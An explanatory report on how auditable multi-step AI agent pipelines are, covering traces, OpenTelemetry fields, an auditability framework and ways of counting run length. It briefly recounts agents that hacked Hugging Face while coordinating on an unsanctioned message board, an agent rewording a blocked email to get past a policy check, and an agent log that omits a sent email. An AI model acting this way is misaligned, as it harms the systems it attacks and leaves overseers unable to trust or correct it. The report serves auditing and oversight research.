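# Measuring how auditable multi-step AI agent pipelines are

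## What is a multi-step agent pipeline, and what record does it leave?

A multi-step agent pipeline is an AI system that completes a task through several linked steps, at least one of which calls a language model (a program that takes in text and produces text). Software companies use such pipelines to write and repair code, and a bank might use one to process loan applications. One execution of a pipeline on one task is called a run. The software around the model usually stores a step-by-step record of the run, called a trace.

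People need traces because pipelines send emails, move money and change databases, and eventually somebody asks why a particular payment went out. Finding the answer can take a minute or a week. Auditability is the degree to which a reviewer can establish from the record what happened, whether the rules allowed it and what was responsible. Structural counts are among the easiest possible predictors of auditability to compute. A structural count is any number that comes from counting the parts of a pipeline or run, or the links between them. A run of eighty steps should be harder to check than a run of eight. Whether it is, and whether a count adds any information beyond the run's length, depends first on what a step is and how much of it the trace preserves.

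### The kinds of step

In a language model call, a program sends the model a block of text, called the context, and gets text back. The context holds the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents the program has added. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so it has information from earlier calls only if the program includes it in the context.

In a tool call, the model writes the name of a tool and the values to pass to it, such as a refund function with an order number and an amount. The surrounding program then runs the tool and adds the result to the context of the next model call. A retrieval fetches documents or stored data for a model to read, typically by searching a collection for passages that match a query. If a pipeline offers its search engine to the model as a tool, the same lookup could appear in the trace as either a tool call or a retrieval.

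A handoff (some engineers say "model hop") passes the work from one model or agent to another. An agent is a model together with its instructions and tools. The receiving model starts from whatever text is passed along with the work. A context transformation rewrites, shortens or filters what the next model will read. The usual example is a summary. Pipelines need these transformations partly because models can accept only a limited amount of text at once. Long contexts also cause problems before they reach that limit. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that even the best models struggle to maintain the quality of their reasoning over long contexts.

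A developer can fix the order of the steps in ordinary code, so that the order lookup always precedes the policy search. Or the model can choose the steps as it goes, in what engineers call a reason-and-act loop, where it reasons about the situation, requests an action, reads the result and reasons again. Huo and colleagues describe loops that continue for dozens or hundreds of steps. Many pipelines mix the two approaches. A reviewer can tell from the source code which steps a fixed pipeline could have taken, but needs the trace of the particular run to know which steps a loop took. Running the pipeline again may not help, because a model's output is partly random and the same request can lead to different tool calls.

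### A refund assistant

An online shop might use a pipeline to handle refund requests. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. A first model reads the message and writes a plan, which ordinary code carries out. After the handoff, a second model decides on the refund and drafts the reply. Here is an invented but realistic trace of the run.

| Step | Type | Input | Output | Time (seconds) | Parent |
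|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plan | model call | customer's message | list of things to look up | 0.0–2.0 | the run |
| 2. Look up the order | tool call | order number | kettle, $60, delivered 41 days ago | 2.1–2.3 | the run |
| 3. Fetch the refund policy | retrieval | "refund for damaged goods" | three passages of the policy | 2.4–2.8 | the run |
| 4. Fetch the customer's history | retrieval | customer number | four earlier conversations | 2.9–3.4 | the run |
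| 5. Summarise everything so far | context transformation | message and results of steps 1–4 | a 150-word summary | 3.5–5.9 | the run |
| 6. Pass the case to a second model | handoff | the summary | decision to refund $60, draft email | 6.0–10.1 | the run |
| 7. Pay the refund | tool call | order number, $60 | payment confirmation | 10.2–10.7 | step 6 |
| 8. Send the email | tool call | draft email | delivery confirmation | 10.8–11.0 | step 6 |

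That makes eight steps: the planning call, three tool calls, two retrievals, one context transformation and one handoff. (The summary and the handoff each contain a model call too, so somebody counting model calls would arrive at three.)

Suppose that one of the three policy passages requires a manager's approval for any refund more than 30 days after delivery, and that the summary in step 5 omits this requirement. The requirement is then missing from the second model's input. The model approves the refund, and the shop pays $60 against its own rules, while the trace records every step as successful.

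The last column gives each step's parent, which is the step that started it. The payment's parent is the handoff, for example. The column does not show where a step's information came from. The $60 first appeared in step 2, went through the summary in step 5 and reached the payment through the second model, but a reviewer has to work that out by comparing the texts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) regards this as a structural gap in current traces, which record what each step did but not what it relied on.

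### The standard format and its defaults

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets standards for recording how software runs, provides the closest thing to a common format for traces. Its basic unit is the span, which records one timed operation with its start, end, parent span and a set of named fields. The project also publishes standard names for the operations and fields used in AI systems, so that traces from different frameworks can be compared.

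An April 2026 version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists eight operations. Three produce model output (chat, plain text completion, and generation of content that may include images or sound), and one turns text into the numerical form that search systems use. The other four are creating an agent, invoking an agent, executing a tool and retrieving documents. A later version adds a ninth, invoking a workflow, and distinguishes agents that run as remote services from agents that run inside the same program.

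Most of the refund run fits this list. The planning call is a chat, the lookups and payments are tool executions and retrievals, and the handoff is an agent invocation. The list has no specific name for the summary step. If a model wrote the summary, it appears as another chat, the same type as the planning call. If a few lines of code cut the text short, the conventions provide no span for it. Developers may add custom operation names, but then the records are no longer comparable across pipelines. Developers also need to take care in recording handoffs. A guide from Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, recommends that the calling agent record the invocation and that every agent have a distinct name, because an unnamed agent appears on the timeline as "Unknown".

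A span's contents matter more than its name. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* grades each field from required down to opt-in, and an opt-in field stays empty until a developer turns it on. The only field that every tool execution must carry is the operation name. The tool's name is recommended, but its arguments and result are opt-in. So are the query and documents of a retrieval, and the instructions, messages and replies of model calls. Even when a developer turns on the documents field, the minimum record for each document is an identifier and a relevance score, which is little use if someone has since edited the document.

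So a trace of the refund run recorded with default settings would leave the input and output columns of the table above blank. It would show the order and duration of the eight events, and probably the names of the models and the number of tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), but not the 41 days or the missing clause.

The project's reasons are that prompts and outputs are often large and often contain personal data, and storing them can be expensive or conflict with privacy law. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, with its own access controls, and putting a reference to it on the span. The April text still listed a common way of writing those references as future work.

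The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, where they still have the status "Development", and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. Under the conventions, existing recording software should by default keep following the version it already uses (1.36 or earlier), so that existing dashboards don't break. According to the version history compiled by Greptime (2026), a database vendor, the retrieval span was only added in version 1.40. Two pipelines that do the same thing can therefore leave different traces, and one of them may show no retrievals. Anyone comparing counts across companies has to account for this difference first.

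### What else goes missing

Besides leaving fields empty, a pipeline may record no span at all for some events. Nian and colleagues find that error paths, retries, fallbacks (switches to a backup method after a failure), approvals and handoffs between agents are often absent from traces or poorly represented in them. Theirs is a position paper, and they base "often" on their reading of other people's work. Their claim is at least consistent with the OpenTelemetry standard, whose list of operation names has none for a retry or an approval.

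The paper's example is close to the refund assistant. An agent queries customer records and then sends an email, and the log shows both actions. But the log omits the agent's earlier attempt to send a different email, the policy check that blocked it, and a person's approval of a reworded version. Without those events, an auditor cannot distinguish an ordinary email from a second attempt to get around a rule. The paper leaves a subtler problem unresolved. A trace with no approval step may mean that nobody approved the action, or that somebody did and no software recorded it.

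### Who reads the trace

People read traces for different reasons. A developer who is debugging wants to find the step to fix. Huo and colleagues divide this task into finding out whether the agent failed, why, and when the failure became inevitable. An ordinary program often stops with an error message where the fault is, but an agent can go wrong early and carry on to a plausible result, as the refund assistant did at step 5. But the developer usually has time, and has access to the source code. In a test environment, the developer can also switch on full recording, which is where OpenTelemetry considers it most suitable.

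An overseer watches a run while it is still going and can stop it. The overseer needs enough information to judge the next action before it happens, and can leave finding the root cause for later. In the refund run, the payment follows the second model's decision by a tenth of a second, so a human overseer can intervene only if the pipeline pauses. Some pipelines do pause. For example, Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that intercepts each tool call before execution and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Its checks added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, which is negligible next to the seconds a model takes to respond, though human review takes longer.

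An investigator who arrives after an incident has to work with whatever the trace contains. Nian and colleagues give the investigator's questions as "What happened? Did the system comply with policy? Who or what was responsible?" The investigator may well be an outsider. If several companies' systems took part, each company may hold only part of the trace.

A 2026 case gives an idea of the scale. Agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days, coordinating on an unsanctioned message board. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from the safety research group Redwood Research investigated and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated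 and Behaved* (2026) reports that they had six days on site and roughly 700 agents to account for.

### Longer runs

A person can easily read eight steps, but runs in practice are often much longer. Huo and colleagues mention more than 40 steps to resolve a reported problem in a software project, and possibly hundreds of calls to outside services for one loan application with many documents. A long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb is about 75,000 English words, or five hours of steady reading. Most of that text is irrelevant to any given failure.

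The tasks that agents can complete are quickly getting longer. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the time skilled humans typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reports a horizon of up to 27 hours for public models on a newer and harder set of largely software tasks, doubling about every 3.6 months.

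The 27-hour figure is uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Dividing 27 hours by 2.3 still leaves almost 12 hours. The horizon is also only a rough guide to the length of a trace, because it measures human working time and a model may need many steps or few for the same task. Still, a pipeline that does days of skilled work, perhaps in hundreds of runs at once, produces far more than its owners can read, so they have to decide which runs to open and where in them to look.

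## What does it mean for a pipeline to be auditable?

Record sufficiency is whether a run's trace contains the information needed to answer the reviewer's question. Without it, opening the run is not worth the trouble. Review effort is the time and skill a reviewer needs to get from a sufficient trace to a correct answer. A pipeline can do well on one and badly on the other.

An auditor can check who approved a payment only if the software records approvals, however short the run. If every payment carries an approval number that a program can look up, even a run of three thousand steps may take a minute to check. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes an agent that ran for 23 days and left 24,035 log entries. The software links each entry to the one that started it and deletes nothing in normal operation, so an operator can trace any stored fact back to when the agent created it. Brady calls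 the evidence anecdotal, and it comes from one system with one operator, but it illustrates how a very long record can still be organised for lookup.

Auditability also differs from observability, monitoring and explainability, which engineers often mention alongside it. A system is observable if it emits enough data for its operators to see how it is behaving, such as which calls are slow and which fail. The refund assistant is observable even with default recording settings, though nobody could tell from that data whether the refund was allowed. Monitoring means watching such data, usually during the run, and reacting to it. A monitor can stop a bad payment without leaving a usable account of why. Explainability concerns why the model itself turned a given input into a given output. An investigator doesn't need to understand the second model's internals to find out that it never received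 the approval clause. Even a perfect explanation of the model's calculation wouldn't reveal whether a manager had approved the refund by phone.

### A verdict with five slots

*Auditable Agents*, an April 2026 position paper by Nian and colleagues, has the most developed definition of auditability for agents. They treat accountability as the goal, meaning that an auditor can decide whether a system complied with policy and who or what was responsible. Auditability is the property of the system that makes this possible, and auditing is the work of reaching that decision.

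They first define the form an audit result should take, V = (s, c, ν, r, σ), and derive one dimension of auditability from each of its five components.

| Slot | Dimension | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| s: the action | action recoverability | the $60 payment |
| c: its context | lifecycle coverage | the lookups, summary and handoff before it, and any retry or approval |
| ν: comply or violate | policy checkability | whether the refund needed a manager's approval and had it |
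| r: the responsible parties | responsibility attribution | the payment tool, the second model, the first model, the customer who asked |
| σ: protection of the record | evidence integrity | whatever stops someone from editing the trace afterwards |

Most of the metrics are proportions. Action coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity is the share of necessary fields that are recorded, averaged over the actions that appear. Suppose an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct a payment: the tool's name, the order number, the amount and the result. With OpenTelemetry's default settings, the payment appears, so it counts as covered, but at best only the tool's name is recorded, so its fidelity is at most 1/4.

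Lifecycle coverage is the share of a run's phases, such as planning, retrying or waiting for approval, that the record reveals. A second metric, gap burden, is the number of steps (or seconds) in the missing phases. Both are necessary because a run with 90% of its phases on record may be missing one step or a thousand.

Policy decidability is the share of stated policies that an auditor can judge as "comply" or "violate" from the record. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which an auditor can recover the whole chain of responsibility, from the component that acted back to the person or system that started the process. The integrity level runs from 0 to 3. At level 0, anyone can change entries unnoticed. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder them. At level 2, each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so an edit breaks the chain of fingerprints.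 At level 3, digital signatures let outsiders verify the record independently.

A run is then auditable, for a given record and set of policies, if all of these metrics reach their thresholds and gap burden stays under its limit. Whoever deploys the pipeline sets the seven thresholds.

### Where length enters the definition

Nian and colleagues define three more metrics, which they call diagnostic and leave out of the thresholds. One of them, attribution chain depth, is the average number of links that an auditor can recover in the chain of responsibility. It is the framework's closest metric to a structural count. Nian and colleagues think a deep chain can make an audit more burdensome but doesn't make the system less auditable. If so, a pipeline with ten handoffs is as auditable as one with two, provided that the record preserves every link.

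Most of the definition uses proportions, which don't depend on the length of a run, so a run of eight steps and a run of eight hundred can both score 100%. There are two exceptions, which the paper doesn't discuss. The first is gap burden, which is an absolute number. If 5% of steps belong to missing phases, a run of 80 steps lacks four and a run of 800 lacks forty, so with a limit of ten, the shorter run would pass and the longer one would fail. The second is attribution completeness, which counts a chain only if every link is recorded. If each link had an independent 95% chance of surviving in the record, auditors could recover about 90% of two-link chains but only 60% of ten-link chains.

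A count of steps or handoffs might still predict insufficient records, because each one is another opportunity to lose something. This is an arithmetical argument rather than an empirical finding, and it applies only where recording is unreliable. Chain depth would be a poor count to use because it averages the links that the auditor recovered, so a long chain with half its links missing can score the same as a short, complete one.

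### One missing field

The paper's only formal proposition concerns structural policies, which are rules that a program can check. Let F be the set of fields needed to check such a policy. If any field in F is missing from the records of every step that could supply it, the policy is undecidable for that run, because a decision requires every field in F. Nian and colleagues concede that this is "not a deep result". It follows almost directly from their definition of "decidable", but its practical consequences are large.

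In the refund example, checking the shop's 30-day rule requires knowing the delivery date, the refund date and whether a manager approved the refund. The order lookup gives the delivery date and the payment time gives the refund date, but the trace has no field for approvals. Nobody approved the refund, but a reviewer with only the trace can't rule out that a manager agreed by phone, so the correct verdict is "undecidable".

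More logging of the same kind doesn't help. The shop could store every prompt in full and expand the trace from eight entries to eight thousand, and none of them would have an approval field. Without that field, the shop also can't check any other rule about approvals, such as rules on large refunds, changes of bank details or customers with a history of fraud. If the payment tool had recorded either an approval number or an explicit "none", a program could have checked for approval almost instantly, however long the run.

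(Taken literally, the proposition is slightly too strict. Had the kettle arrived two weeks later, the refund would have come 27 days after delivery and complied with or without an approval, yet the formal verdict would still be "undecidable" because approval is on the rule's list of required fields. A deployer can avoid this by splitting the rule into cases.)

This kind of gap is common in the recorded runs that researchers use to test agent security. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) found no explicit approvals in 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 6 in 483 attack sequences from STAC and 2 in 571 records from R-Judge. None of the three collections had real timestamps either. The researchers therefore could not evaluate rules that depended on approvals or elapsed time.

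In AgentDojo, the cause is more basic than the record format. The user sends only one message, at the start, so nobody has the opportunity to approve anything. Kekatos and colleagues compared this with τ-bench, a collection of airline and retail conversations in which the user speaks about seven times per run. In 52.5% of 1,980 τ-bench runs, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything. τ-bench instructs its agents to ask for permission, so the number of turns alone doesn't explain the difference. Approval adds a step to a run, but a run with that step can be easier to audit than a shorter run without it.

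A more direct test is to keep the runs the same and change only the record. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) did this in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, using 120 runs in which they had planted faults. A program tried to trace each failure to the step that caused it. It found the right step in 10.8% of runs with records like OpenTelemetry's standard spans, in 16.7% with a log of tool calls, and in 98.3% with records of everything that passed between the parts of the system, including where each text came from and what each summary dropped. That last figure fell to 48.3% without the fields on where text came from, and to 83.3% without the comparison of texts before and after rewriting.

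Run length can't explain these differences, since the runs were identical. The 98.3% is probably an overestimate, because the authors planted the faults in software they had written and designed the fuller records to catch such faults. No people reviewed the traces, so the experiment tests whether the records are sufficient but doesn't measure how much effort it takes to review them.

### Complete records and genuine approvals

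A record can mislead even when every field is filled in. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), a follow-up from the same group as *Auditable Agents*, describes an invented firm that declares that "a person approves every external email". The firm's policy required a permission from a separate authorisation server, naming the recipient and the attachment. For one email, the server had issued no permission, and the approval field recorded only a user's confirmation in the agent's chat window, which did not meet the policy.

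In another of the cases, the agent's log is signed and passes every check, but it lists three emails when the firm's mail gateway delivered four. Signatures can only protect entries that somebody wrote. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. The fingerprint chain on a log kept by the agent's own software flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

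This exposes a problem with the metrics in *Auditable Agents*. Action coverage is the number of recorded actions divided by the number that took place, but an auditor who has only the record doesn't know how many took place. Lifecycle coverage and attribution completeness have the same problem. An experimenter in a laboratory knows what happened, but in practice an auditor needs a second source that the pipeline doesn't control, such as the payment processor's ledger in the refund example. According to Zhao, without independent evidence that could reveal a missing action, an auditor can sometimes refute a claim about all of an agent's actions but can never confirm it.

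### The evidence for a gap, and for closing it

Nian and colleagues support their position with results from three tools, all of which they built themselves, as they acknowledge.

Nian and colleagues use Agent Audit, a program that inspects an agent's code and configuration without running it, to argue that current systems fall short. In a test by Zhang, Nian and Zhao (2026), the program detected 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities and raised 6 false alarms. A scan of six prominent open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept a model's output without validating it. Nian and colleagues regard the scan as a lower bound on the problem, reasoning that projects with basic security gaps are unlikely to meet the stricter demands of auditing.

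That inference is loose, because whether a tool accepts dangerous input doesn't determine whether it logs its calls. The 617 may also include many false alarms. When the group scanned OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, with a later version of the program, automatic triage marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw deliberately gives its extensions broad privileges. *AgentLens* (2026) similarly notes that a weakness found in code may be impossible to trigger in an actual run. The scan is therefore reasonable evidence of careless security but weak evidence about record-keeping.

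Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, which intercepts tool calls before they run, added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds and at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. It stopped all 48 prepared attacks, raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and signed its records. These results are good evidence that a pipeline can keep such records without much delay. However, nobody in the experiment used the records for an audit, and Aegis captures the immediate caller more reliably than the chain of callers behind it. It also works at the level of tool calls, and Shah and Kathrotia note that it doesn't record rewriting steps. In the refund run, it could have recorded the payment perfectly without recording that the clause had disappeared in the summary.

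The remaining tool is for cases where the logs are lost. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that hides a signal in each agent's text by slightly biasing its choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later work out which agent wrote which passage. With four to six agents, the method attributed between 82% and 87% of tokens correctly, and accuracy fell by only a few percentage points as the number of agents rose. The paper also tested three automated methods for identifying the agent responsible for a failure, using transcripts of failed runs with the agents' names removed. They were correct in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases with the hidden signal and in at most 4.2% without it.

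That is a real gain, but the answer was still wrong at least three times in four. The method also requires every agent to cooperate in advance, and heavy rewriting of the text erodes the signal. It recovers only authorship, so an auditor could learn that the second model wrote the customer's email without learning whether a manager had approved the refund.

The three sets of results come from different systems. Nian and colleagues say they have not yet completely audited a single deployed system.

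### The Auditability Card

The paper proposes an Auditability Card for immediate use, a short disclosure form modelled on the documentation that developers publish with AI models. It has one question for each of the five dimensions and a sixth about missing logs. The authors fill in a partial card for Aegis, and the last column below gives one for the refund assistant with default recording.

| Question | Aegis | Refund assistant |
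|---|---|---|
| What actions does the system record? | tool calls with arguments, output, time and decision | steps and timings, without contents |
| Which phases does the record cover? | allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls; no delegation chains | model calls, tool calls and retrievals; no approvals |
| What policies can a program check? | configurable rules, with each decision stored | rules about the order and timing of steps |
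| What chain of responsibility is available? | immediate caller and session; the rest is partial | the parent of each step |
| What protects the record? | signatures and a fingerprint chain | depends on where the shop stores it |
| What happens if logs are missing? | no built-in recovery | no built-in recovery |

Nian and colleagues want research papers and benchmarks to include the card, agent frameworks to generate part of it automatically, and marketplaces for agent skills to require it. A buyer could read the refund assistant's column in a minute and learn, among other things, that the shop can't check its own approval rule. The card has no question about how long a typical run is or how long a person needs to review one.

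### Objections

Nian and colleagues argue that existing dashboards are not enough, because a dashboard can display every prompt and tool name and still omit approvals, callers and protection against editing. The refund trace supports this. They agree that blocking bad actions, which some people consider more important than investigating them later, matters a great deal. But an allowed action still needs a trace and a blocked one still needs an explanation, and Aegis produces records as a by-product of blocking.

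Many failures originate outside the model, in changed tools, updated skills or human approvals. This is the reply to a third objection, that better-behaved models will make audits less necessary. In the refund assistant, for example, the second model made a sensible decision based on a faulty summary.

The authors are less convincing on overhead and privacy. They suggest selective recording, redaction, encryption and storing fingerprints in place of text. Their delay figures answer the concern about speed, but they concede that they don't establish which privacy measures would leave a record good enough for an audit. A redacted field can make a policy undecidable, just as a missing one can.

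### What the framework leaves unmeasured

Whether a run counts as auditable depends largely on the thresholds, and the paper gives no empirical guidance on how to set them. A deployer who chooses lenient thresholds can declare almost any run auditable. Even a threshold that looks strict can let an important gap through, because policy decidability gives every policy equal weight. If the shop has ten policies and requires 90% of them to be decidable, the refund run can pass even though nobody can check the approval rule.

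The framework also has no metric for a reviewer's time or accuracy. Its diagnostic metrics include audit detection latency and verification cost, but the first is the delay until a violation can be determined from the record, whether or not anyone has noticed it, and the second is the time it takes to verify the record's integrity. Nian and colleagues considered interpretability as a possible sixth dimension and decided that record fidelity largely covers it. That seems wrong, because a delivery date counts the same toward fidelity whether it is in an eight-row table or buried in 100,000 tokens of text.

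The omission of run length is easier to understand given that the framework is limited to structural policies. A program can check an approval number in eighty thousand steps almost as easily as in eight, so length hardly matters for those policies once the fields are there. But somebody has to read the text to judge whether a summary preserved the sense of a refund policy or whether an email misled a customer, and there the length of a run could matter a great deal. Zhao outlines an experiment that would begin to measure this, though the group has not run it. It would plant known violations, delete selected fields and records, and score both the verdicts (including correct answers of "undecidable") and the time per check.

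## What can be counted in an agent run, and how?

The length of a run can be counted in several ways. The refund run has eight steps but only three model calls, and its longest chain of dependent steps is either six or eight, depending on how one draws it. Anyone testing whether longer runs take more effort to review must first choose a count and define it precisely enough that two people with the same trace get the same number.

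| Count | What adds one to it | Refund run |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | any operation with its own entry in the trace | 8 |
| Model calls | one request to a language model, with its reply | 3 |
| Tool calls | one request from a model or program to run a named tool | 3 |
| Retrievals | one query to a store of documents or data | 2 |
| Handoffs | one transfer of the work to another model or agent | 1 |
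| Context transformations | one rewriting, shortening or filtering of what the next model will read | 1 |
| Tokens | one word fragment of text | depends on the rule |

The rows overlap because some steps contain model calls and some traces record retrievals as tool calls. The rule for handoffs also has to specify whether the second model reporting back to the first counts as another handoff.

Tokens need the most care because there are two very different totals. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the context. The trace then contains 50,000 tokens of distinct text, which a reviewer might have to read. But the program resends the whole context with every call, so the model processes 1,000 + 2,000 + ... + 50,000 = 1,275,000 tokens. This larger total affects the bill and depends heavily on how the agent plans. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani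 and colleagues (2026) had models answer the same questions either by planning all their tool calls in advance or by choosing one call at a time. Choosing one at a time used between 1.3 and 4.7 times as many input tokens, with no consistent gain in accuracy.

### Drawing a run as a graph

The counts in the table don't show how the steps are connected. A graph can show this, with each step as a node and an edge from it to every step that follows from it. The longest path is the number of nodes in the longest chain along the edges. Breadth is the number of nodes divided by the longest path, or the average number of steps that could run in parallel. A loop is a return to an earlier node.

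The cyclomatic number is M = E − N + 2P, where E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes and P the number of connected parts. An unbranched chain has one edge fewer than it has nodes, so M = 1, and each extra edge between existing nodes of a connected graph adds one. The measure comes from research on program code, where it counts the independent paths through a program. It tends to rise with the program's length, as *Not All Code Is Equal* (2026) notes.

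In the refund run, the order lookup, the policy search and the customer history lookup ran one after another. None of them needs the others' results, so the shop could also run all three at once. The plan would then lead to all three steps, and each of them would lead to the summary.

| Measure | One after another | Three lookups in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes (N) | 8 | 8 |
| Edges (E) | 7 | 9 |
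| Longest path | 8 | 6 |
| Breadth | 1 | 1.33 |
| M (with P = 1) | 7 − 8 + 2 = 1 | 9 − 8 + 2 = 3 |

In both versions, a reviewer has the same eight entries to read, and the summary still omits the approval clause. Yet the longest path is a quarter shorter in the parallel version and M is three times as large, so the parallel version is simpler by the first measure and more complex by the second.

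The result also depends on which edges one draws. The summarising model reads the plan as well as the three results, and adding an edge for the plan raises M to 4. The parent column of the trace gives a different graph, where the run is the parent of steps 1 to 6 and the handoff is the parent of steps 7 and 8. Every step has exactly one parent, so this graph is a tree. M is always 1 for a tree, so computing it from the parent links of a standard trace gives 1 however large or complex the run was. A graph of what each step relied on would be more informative, but as Nian and colleagues point out, current traces don't record that.

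### Designs and runs

All of these measures can describe either a pipeline's design (its code or diagram) or a single run. Reviewers can get counts from the design before the pipeline is deployed, and counts from each run can later help them decide which of a thousand runs to open.

M mostly reflects choices in a design, but in a run those choices have already been made, so M reflects parallel work or repetition instead. Suppose the refund assistant's design lets the second model refuse a refund and go straight to the email. The extra edge gives the design M = 2, but each run takes only one route, so it is a plain chain with M = 1.

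The difference is greatest for agents that choose their own steps. The design of a reason-and-act loop can have just two nodes, one for the model and one for its tools, with an edge in each direction. This gives M = 2 whether a run takes 8 steps or 800.

The best data on the size of designs come from n8n, a platform where people build automated workflows by connecting boxes on a canvas. *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured 10,803 public templates, about half of which include an AI operation. The median template has 17 nodes, 12 edges and a longest path of 8. Only 17% of the templates are purely sequential, 49% have exactly one branch or merge, and 24% contain at least one loop. These counts describe the templates but don't predict anything, and they are a poor guide to runs. In one of the paper's examples, a model classifies customer reviews in a loop, so a single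 node would make five hundred model calls if there were five hundred reviews.

Disconnected pieces in a graph can also inflate M, and this probably affects the n8n figures. A connected graph with 17 nodes needs at least 16 edges, so many of these templates must consist of separate pieces, possibly because n8n also stores the notes that people write on the canvas as nodes. Each unconnected note would then add 1 to M, as much as a real decision does. For example, a graph with 17 nodes, 12 edges and no branches has five pieces, which gives M = 12 − 17 + 10 = 5.

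### Same work, different counts

Even a plain count of tool calls can mislead. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs from eight models that answer questions by searching the web, to test how well other models find the errors. They counted both tool calls and atomic operations. A tool call is one structured request, however many items it contains, and an atomic operation is one search query or web address. A request with three queries is therefore one call and three operations. The average run had 36.7 calls and 57.3 operations.

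All eight models used the same surrounding software and the same two tools, but they differed greatly in how much they packed into a request. These are the averages per run for four of them:

| Model | Messages | Tool calls | Atomic operations | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 58.0 | 28.1 | 79.5 | 89,200 |
| OpenResearcher | 83.8 | 40.4 | 36.8 | 41,400 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 16.6 | 6.9 | 25.5 | 32,800 |
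| Quest-35B | 32.9 | 14.9 | 20.8 | 27,300 |

OpenResearcher's runs are 44% longer than Kimi's when measured in tool calls, but less than half as long when measured in atomic operations. OpenResearcher has fewer operations than calls because some of its requests to open web pages contained no addresses, and an empty request counts as one call and zero operations. Operations are probably the better measure of review effort here, since each one returns material that somebody may have to read, but this is a guess about reviewers that can't be checked with these data.

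Liang and colleagues advise caution in comparing rows of the token column, because they measured each model's text with that model's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The same web page can therefore count as more tokens in one row than in another. Running all the traces through one tokenizer, or counting characters, would remove this discrepancy.

Developers can lower the step count without reducing the work. If the shop wrapped the order lookup and the two retrievals in a single function called "get case file", the run would drop from eight steps to six, and a trace that didn't record the calls inside the function would show three sources as one entry. Coding agents do something similar when they write a short script that makes several changes at once. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209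 runs and found that GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions per task, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8 on the same 110 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol made 72% of its edits through Python scripts, so its lower count doesn't necessarily mean that its runs are half as hard to check.

Action counts also depend on settings. With the same tasks and surrounding software, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort increased its average from 24.2 actions to 43.4. Claude Opus 4.8's average rose from 31.3 to 54.4 between its lowest and highest settings in the study. Some of the additional actions were checks. The share of Opus runs in which the agent inspected its workspace after its last edit rose from 13% to 67%. These checks lengthen the trace but also add evidence that a reviewer can use.

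Counting also requires a rule for retries. Badertdinov and Golubev include malformed and rejected requests in their totals, which seems right for auditing because a blocked attempt can be the most important event in a run. A trace that stores only successful calls would give a lower count. How often an agent repeats a call can also depend on how it plans. Otani and colleagues found that, on questions that combined several searches, Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical tool call in 45.5% of tasks when it chose one call at a time and in 5.9% when it planned ahead.

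Finally, a count can only include what the software recorded. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) presents a library that evaluates agents from their traces, and reports that some of the formats it reads keep only a flat list of tool names. Such a list doesn't show whether the agent requested two calls together or waited for the first result before making the second. When a trace lacks the fields a metric needs, the library marks the metric as unscored instead of entering a zero. Retrieval counts should also be marked as unscored when the software doesn't record retrievals.

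### What the published measures predict

Several research groups have proposed graph measures for agents, but none tested a measure against how hard a run is to review. Wu and colleagues studied 20 people reviewing runs, but they compared ways of displaying a run and did not relate the participants' performance to the size of the graph. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) comes somewhat closer by testing counts from source code and prompts against maintenance trouble, but those counts describe a design rather than a run.

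*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of run graphs. It covers 4,000 runs in which two coding agents, each paired with four models, tried to fix the same 500 reported software problems. The graphs merge identical actions into one node, so an agent that repeats an action creates a loop. The study's six measures are the number of distinct actions, transitions between actions, and loops, the average loop length, and two measures of how widely the agent moved through the project's folders and files.

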